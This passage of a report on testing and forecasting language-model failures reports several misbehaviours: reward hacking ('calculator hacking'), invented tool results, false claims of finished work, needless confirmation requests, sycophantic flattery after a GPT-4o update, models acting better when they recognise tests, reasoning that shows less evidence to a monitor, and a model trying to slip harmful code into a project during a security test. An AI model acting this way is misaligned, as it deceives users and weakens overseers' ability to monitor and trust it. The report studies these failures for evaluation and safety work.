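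*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes the opposite error, which occurs when a single input can reveal many new things. In its example, the 100th run of a program enters code that no earlier run had reached, and the number of code sections seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing formula then gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one section seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3/100, or 3%. On real software, their method's typical error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A similar problem would arise with language models if a tester counted several faults in one long answer as separate discoveries.

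Böhme notes that all these estimates apply only to inputs that the testing tool can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives a similar condition for security: the estimate holds if the attacker's tools and resources are no better than the tester's. If a paraphrasing program wrote the 10,000 tests, 0.12% is the chance that its next paraphrase, not a user's next question, reveals a new kind of bug.

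### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A model that passes a test may have come close to failing it. The same query can produce a harmless answer 999 times and a bad one the next time. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use this to forecast failures that haven't yet happened. For each query x they measure the elicitation probability,

p(x) = the chance that a randomly generated answer to x shows the behaviour in question.

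Testers can estimate p(x), the probability that query x produces the behaviour, by running the query many times. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can calculate p(x) directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token.

Most queries have very low elicitation probabilities, but the highest one tends to rise as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

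ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. Let ψ(n) be the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values gives some reason to expect that, for large n,

ψ(n) ≈ α + β · log n,

where α and β are constants. On a graph of ψ(n) against log n, this is a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

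Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. A straight line in ψ means the size of the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Here it fell from 6 to 4 as n grew from 100 to 1,000, so the factor is two thirds.

| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
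|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (0.0001%) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to fail about once in 60 runs.

Many weak queries can also add up to a large risk. If each of n queries runs once, the chance of at least one failure is

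1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 500,000 queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, this comes to 39%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024. To study misuse, they had a language model generate up to 100,000 queries for dangerous information on each of 19 topics. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with the results on much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

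A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the test sizes tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within this margin. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If both figures are for the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

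The forecasts for the worst misuse query were too low 34% of the time. Underestimates matter most because they would make a developer think a model was safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated 72% of the time. Some error is unavoidable because the worst of 90,000 queries depends partly on chance.

The researchers also gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probability of the bad answer under the worst set of instructions was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one.

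In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. They chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% if they had always chosen the more frequent winner.

The method requires the small test and the later queries to come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the researchers drew both from the same pool. After deployment the queries may differ from the test, because attackers change their approach when it fails and users find new uses for a model. The developer must also specify the behaviour in advance, since p(x) is undefined until someone decides which answers count as failures. A forecast for one behaviour can't be used to predict another that nobody thought to measure.

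In principle, the method could also work for oversensitivity bugs. A tester could reword a question in 1,000 ways, measure the probability of a wrong answer for each wording, and forecast the worst of 100,000 wordings. Jones and colleagues didn't try this. The method should work best if the probability of a wrong answer rises gradually from one wording to the next. If one phrase in 50,000 causes a wrong answer every time and similar phrases cause none, a tester probably couldn't detect the problem from the ten highest probabilities among 1,000 wordings.

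### Proving that no listed substitution changes the answer

For some perturbations, researchers can prove that a model is robust instead of testing a sample of them. A model has certified robustness on an input if someone has proved that no combination of listed changes to it, usually word substitutions, will change the model's answer.

Testing every combination of word substitutions is infeasible because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. If each word in a ten-word sentence has two substitutes, there are three choices per word and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of the sentence. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight substitutes per word in film reviews, and the median review had 10³¹ versions. A computer that tested a billion versions a second would need more than 300 trillion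 years to test them all.

Jia and colleagues instead calculate the range of values that the substitutions can produce. A very simple classifier, for example, might give each word a score and label a review positive if the total is above zero.

| Word | Scores of the word and its substitutes | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | best 2.0, better 1.1, finest 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| films | films 0.1, movies −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
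| made | made 0.0, delivered −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Adding the lowest scores gives the lowest possible total, 0.6, so a single sum proves that all twelve combinations are positive. A longer review needs more additions, but the work grows in proportion to the review's length, while the number of combinations multiplies.

A neural network represents each word as a long list of numbers. Jia and colleagues find the lowest and highest value of each number across the substitutes, then calculate the range of every value in the next layer and each layer after it, up to the answer. If the correct answer still scores highest in the worst case, this proves that no combination of the substitutes can make the model answer incorrectly.

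The ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a later layer calculates x − x. The result is always 0, but a calculation that uses only the two ranges gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so a failed proof doesn't mean the model has a bug. To keep the ranges narrow, Jia and colleagues trained the model to reduce the worst-case error as well as the ordinary error.

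The next table gives their results for a small neural network on film reviews. They also attacked each model with a program that searched for combinations of substitutions that would make it fail. The true share of reviews that the model gets right under every combination lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Training | Right on unaltered reviews | Proved right under every combination | Right after the search |
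|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With four altered copies of each review | – | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To reduce the worst-case error | 81% | 74.2% | 75.0% |

Data augmentation helped far less than in Ribeiro and colleagues' repair, because four copies cover almost none of the 10³¹ versions. The worst-case training lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 points. The proofs for 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, while the search took more than three hours.

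Jia and colleagues considered a more obvious solution, making the model treat every word and its substitutes as the same word, but found that it would erase important differences. If A can replace B and B can replace C, all three must share one representation. Following such chains put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The model would not have been oversensitive to swaps among those words, but it would have been extremely overstable.

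### Where the guarantee ends

Jia and colleagues' proofs cover only the listed substitutions, not inserting, deleting or reordering words. Contracting "What is" to "What's" merges two words into one, so a model could pass every proof and still have the bug that Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2018. Like a short list of replacement rules, a substitution list covers only some of the ways people reword things. As with the handwritten digits, the proofs also cover any listed substitution that changes the meaning.

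Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tried to cover a richer range of perturbations. They changed letters, words and whole sentences, converted each version into a list of numbers that defines a point, and drew a box around the points. They then tried to prove that a neural network classifies every point in the box the same way. If the proof succeeds, it covers any rewording whose point falls inside the box, even if nobody listed it.

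However, most points in such a box don't correspond to any sentence, so a proof about infinitely many points may cover very few sentences a person could write. Smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain even fewer sentences. A box can also include a sentence with a different meaning. In one of Casadio and colleagues' examples, a chatbot must say it is a machine when a user asks. A language model rephrased a question about whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the point for that sentence is inside the box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it as a question about being human.

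### Certificates for larger models

Calculating ranges layer by layer is impractical for most large language models, and impossible for outsiders when the company keeps the model's internals secret. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the model's outputs. A program makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each one, and returns the most common answer. *SAFER* (2020) alters the copies by substituting random synonyms. It needs to evaluate only altered copies of the original input to certify the answer against all the listed substitutions.

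A version that hides words shows why a vote can provide a guarantee. Suppose each copy keeps s of the n words, chosen at random, and hides the rest. If someone changes d words, the chance that a copy hides all the changed words is C(n − d, s) / C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Such a copy looks the same as before, so the model's answer can't be affected by the change. The share of votes for any answer can therefore move by at most

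Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, a sentence has 20 words, each copy keeps 4 of them, and the model answers "positive" for 95% of the copies. Changing two words can move at most 37% of the votes, so "positive" keeps a majority of at least 58%. Changing three words could move up to 51%, so the certificate covers at most two changes. Keeping fewer words would allow more changes, but the model would have to classify the sentence from even fewer words.

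In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied a method of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is old but much larger than Jia and colleagues' network. They made 1,000 copies of each input, filled the hidden positions with synonyms, and discarded copies whose meaning seemed to have drifted. The table gives the average number of changed words they could certify.

| Task | Changed words certified, on average |
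|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 1.58 |
| Topic of news articles | 3.51 |
| School mathematics problems | 1.16 |

These certificates are weaker than Jia and colleagues' proofs because they rest on a random sample of copies and have a confidence level of 95%. They also depend on an assumption about the synonyms. A hidden word doesn't affect the vote, but a synonym depends on the word it replaced, so a changed word can influence the answer even in a copy meant to hide it. Wang and colleagues include a factor for how stable this step is, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that factor.

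The certificate also applies to the majority vote, so a product that sends each question to GPT-3.5 once doesn't have the guarantee.

Research on certificates for word substitutions was ongoing in June 2026 with *S-GBT* (2026). Substitutions change the text much less than the free paraphrases in experiments such as *Brittlebench*. Someone who retells a school mathematics problem in their own words usually changes far more than the one word that Wang and colleagues could typically certify.

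## Predictions before release compared with behaviour in use

Proofs and test scores describe how a model handles inputs that a tester chose, but users can type anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world, and gives several reasons for it.

Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often find the right option through a shortcut. Even a sound benchmark may not predict behaviour in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Testers also can't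 think of every way a model might fail. Models trained to refuse harmful requests have answered some of them when the user put the request in the past tense.

To measure the gap, a developer has to predict how often a model will misbehave, release it, and count.

### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared predictions made before release with behaviour in use. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, tests a new model on messages that users sent to the previous one.

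1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour on the list, a language model grades every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
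5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's replies to real users and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the others involved deception, such as telling a user that work was continuing in the background when it wasn't.

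The researchers included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, OpenAI's own staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API through which other companies build the models into their products. The results therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT conversations and may not hold, for example, for a hospital's program that uses the same model through the API.

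The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the closest to real predictions. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

### How accurate the forecasts were

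The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
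| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting information as true despite reasoning that it isn't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate for tool results tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. The forecasts in the last three rows each wrongly predicted a fall. Across all the models, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

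Developers often want to know only whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a test OpenAI already used, a collection of difficult real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This test covers nine kinds of harmful content. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

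Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test couldn't show a change in either direction. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so the results for all 27 changes, large and small, also matter. The simulation got 20 of them right and the difficult prompts 16.

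Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates, so a developer who assumed that nothing would change would have done nearly as well on this measure.

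The researchers had registered the prediction that the simulation would beat this assumption. To test it, they scored each forecast p with

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of replies flagged in real use and N is the number checked. A lower score is better, and on average the true rate gets the lowest. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The statistical test gave p = 0.66, which is no support for the prediction.

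A few common kinds of misbehaviour largely determine that average. Without the kind in which the model presents information as true despite its own reasoning, the simulation would have done better on average. It also did better when there was a larger change to predict, with the smaller error for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

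The comparison with the difficult prompts is also uncertain. The simulation's forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were better on average than those from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result shouldn't count as confirmation. For the forecasts they registered before the release, p was 0.13.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

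GPT-5.1 had a new fault called calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the developer wanted. Williams and colleagues later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 and their auditor found the fault, so the method could have revealed it before any user encountered it.

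The method then underestimated the same fault in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The fault had become three times as common as in GPT-5.2, but a developer relying on the forecast would have thought it was almost solved.

To find out where such errors come from, the researchers ran a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this new simulation, and R the real rate. Then

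F/R = (F/S) · (S/R).

F and S come from the same model and software, so F/S measures the effect of a change in what users write. S and R come from the same model and mix of users, so S/R measures how far the simulation differs from the real product. The two errors can partly cancel. If F/S is 1.5 and S/R is 0.5, the forecast F is 75% of the real rate R.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from S/R. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, future forecasts should be considerably better, but they haven't yet shown this with new predictions.

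Changes in what users write were a smaller problem, though they may be harder to fix. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the models' background instructions. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods, and now think the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

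Tool use makes replaying a task difficult in a more basic way. An agent working on a company's code may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. The files have usually changed by the time of the replay, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. This model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

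They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff and asked a judge model to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might notice differences that this one missed.

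### The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers or users intend, above a certain rate. They set the threshold with a calculation. They assumed that the audit finds any new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. To be 95% sure of catching all of them, they needed the chance of missing any one of them to be no more than 0.05/10, or 0.5%. The threshold θ therefore satisfies

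P(fewer than 10 cases in N replies, if the true rate is θ) = 0.005.

For N = 700,000, θ is about 0.0029%, or one reply in 35,000. A fault at that rate would occur 20 times in the sample on average, and fewer than ten times in only one of 200 such samples. The threshold is nearly seven times the limit from the rule of three, which assumes that a tester notices every case.

As predicted, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. The assumption that it finds any misbehaviour that occurs ten times is poorly supported, because the only evidence is that it found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where the fault was fairly common.

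### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, including mathematics and programming benchmarks. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came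 from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In tests for scheming or cheating, the model mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. In the replay, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

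The similarity isn't surprising for chat, since the replayed messages are real. Replays of agents' work are harder to make convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks by the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The comparison is rough because several models did the original work, but Astra seems to have detected something artificial fairly often. The judge model also misidentified the replay as the real run 42.6% of the time, less often than in the earlier study.

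In this replay, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, so test awareness that the models put in writing doesn't explain the difference. But the monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than Sol's does, so Astra's lower count may partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

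Awareness of being evaluated was much higher in ordinary tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence about its alignment either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because the company had only three days.

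Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security challenges without telling it whether it could use the internet. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the task, for example by trying to slip harmful code into someone else's software project. Astra often considered that the project might be fake, and it was. If Astra attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds.

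### A version for outsiders

Only a model's developer can replay its private conversations. To test how well outsiders could predict a model's behaviour, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to share their chats.

Forecasts made without OpenAI's private data were less accurate but still useful. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made with it. Their predictions of which of two models would have the lower rate of some misbehaviour were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for deception and similar faults from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due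 to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The public chats revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. Most of the chats predate the fault by about two years, but old messages can still trigger it in a new model. The forecasts of individual rates were imprecise, with 95% of them within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

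The errors were far larger for six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so someone checking a coding agent would learn little from them.

### When people use a model's answer to make a decision

A replay predicts what a model will write, but someone then has to read it and decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Each participant had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.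 Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they would normally use at home. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. In a third version, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
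| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used their normal sources, mostly search engines and health websites, were significantly better at naming a relevant condition than people who used a chatbot. The two groups were about equally good at choosing an action.

Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. When users described the symptoms themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message left out something important, and only 7 of those 16 users supplied more later. Users then often left the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models typically mentioned about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of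 all their suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which was barely better.

A replay would capture the incomplete messages, because it uses what people typed. But it ends with the model's reply, so even a perfect forecast of the replies would not have shown that about half of the people who had seen a relevant condition in the conversation didn't name one afterwards.

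Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and situation, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, while real people varied much more. The simulation also didn't reliably show which situations were difficult. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing an action, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two scores. Scores on medical exam questions were no better a guide, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic where its users scored under 20%.

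The study also contains a possible natural example of an oversensitivity bug. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A single pair can't show whether the wording or random variation caused the difference, but such an error could be fatal.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions or clearer explanations of their advice. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone who is really ill might describe it more fully or be too worried to read the answer carefully. Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether better models will help users or just widen the gap between the knowledge in the models and what people get from them.

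### What a replay can't cover

The messages in a replay come from people using an older model. If a new model can do something the older one couldn't, such as operate a new tool, few of the old messages will involve it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from a series of similar models, don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. New laws, world events and school holidays also change what people ask.

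Users also adapt to a model. They may rephrase a question after a poor answer, or trust the model with a more important task after a good one. The simulation regenerates only one reply. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but even a simulation of several turns doesn't reproduce the habits people develop over weeks of use.

Rare faults may not appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The company therefore continues to use red teaming and other targeted tests for rare but severe harm.

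Graders can also count only the faults they look for, and none of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour is an oversensitivity bug. The closest is presenting false information as true, but a reply counts only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is false. If adding a second question mark made a model give the wrong length for the Rhine, and nothing in its reasoning contradicted the figure, the graders would probably pass the reply. They see each message in only one wording, so they have no second reply to compare with the first.

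Replay could be adapted to find such bugs. A random sample of real messages would show how many contain the word "colour", which flip rates don't measure. A developer could then reword each message, run both versions several times, and estimate how often a harmless change of wording alters the answer in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues didn't try this, but their method already provides the hardest part, a representative sample of how people phrase things.

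## Incident reports from deployed systems

Developers also learn what their tests missed when users complain about a released model. In a few cases, they have published detailed accounts of the change that caused the fault, the tests it had passed and the fix. Only one of these faults closely resembles an oversensitivity bug, but the others got past the same kinds of tests developers would use to find one.

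### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, rating the replies with several reward signals, and making highly rated replies more likely. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

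A small shift in weight can change which reply wins. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it has 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and so did the A/B test with a small number of users. But the A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it favoured the same replies that the new reward signal had favoured in training. Held-out data has a similar weakness when it is missing the same kinds of cases as the training data.

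Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery during the hands-on testing. No release test measured flattery, although OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and early usage had made the problem clear. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the background instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. They began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, so the fault lasted about five days at most.

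A test for flattery would probably have caught this, and OpenAI said it was adding one to its release process. It's less clear that the testers' unease should have stopped the release. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and a company that acted on every doubt would also block good updates.

Flattery is oversensitivity only when it depends on parts of the input that shouldn't affect the answer. A model that praises a bad plan however the user describes it would pass every invariance test. But adding the user's opinion to a factual question doesn't change the right answer, so a tester could add one and check whether the model's answer moves towards it.

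### Faults in the servers that run Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing from 4 September |
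| Stray characters and obvious code errors in replies | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
| Probable tokens disappeared from the candidates | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a one-million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more there. The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English reply.

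The third bug goes back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token because different steps of the calculation used numbers of different precision. For example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4993. A step that uses 16-bit numbers rounds this to 0.5. If a later step keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5, but uses the unrounded value, it drops that token.

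Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they thought they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With some models and some sizes of batch, this method occasionally picked tokens that were entirely wrong. Switching debugging tools on or off could also make the fault appear or disappear.

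Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. It says its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also too noisy. If a model normally gets 80% of a 1,000-question benchmark right, and 0.8% of the requests go to faulty servers that answer every question wrong, the expected score falls only to 79.4%. Random variation in such a score is typically about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

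Users send far more requests than a benchmark contains. If each message has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong kind of server, someone who sends 50 messages has a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, actually had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more severely, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

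The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company had corrected the routing on its own platform and Google's by 16 September, six weeks after the fault began, and was still working on Amazon's.

Catching each fault would have required a different test. A simple check for unexpected characters can find the second, and Anthropic has added one. The routing fault arose only when real requests reached real servers, so no test of the model before release could have found it. Anthropic's remedy is to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. For the third fault, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones and replaced the approximate method with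 an exact one.

These faults are not oversensitivity, since the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. But they can mislead a tester looking for oversensitivity, even one who runs each wording many times. If all the runs of one wording happen to reach a healthy server and all the runs of the other reach a faulty one, the difference will look like a strong, repeatable effect of wording. The tester can reduce this risk by alternating between the two wordings from run to run.

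### A length limit in Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating new complaints, mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, all in the product built around the model. Developers using the same models through the API weren't affected, so a benchmark run through the API would not have detected the problems. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, notes that the many complaints had real causes, even though the problems were not in the models themselves.

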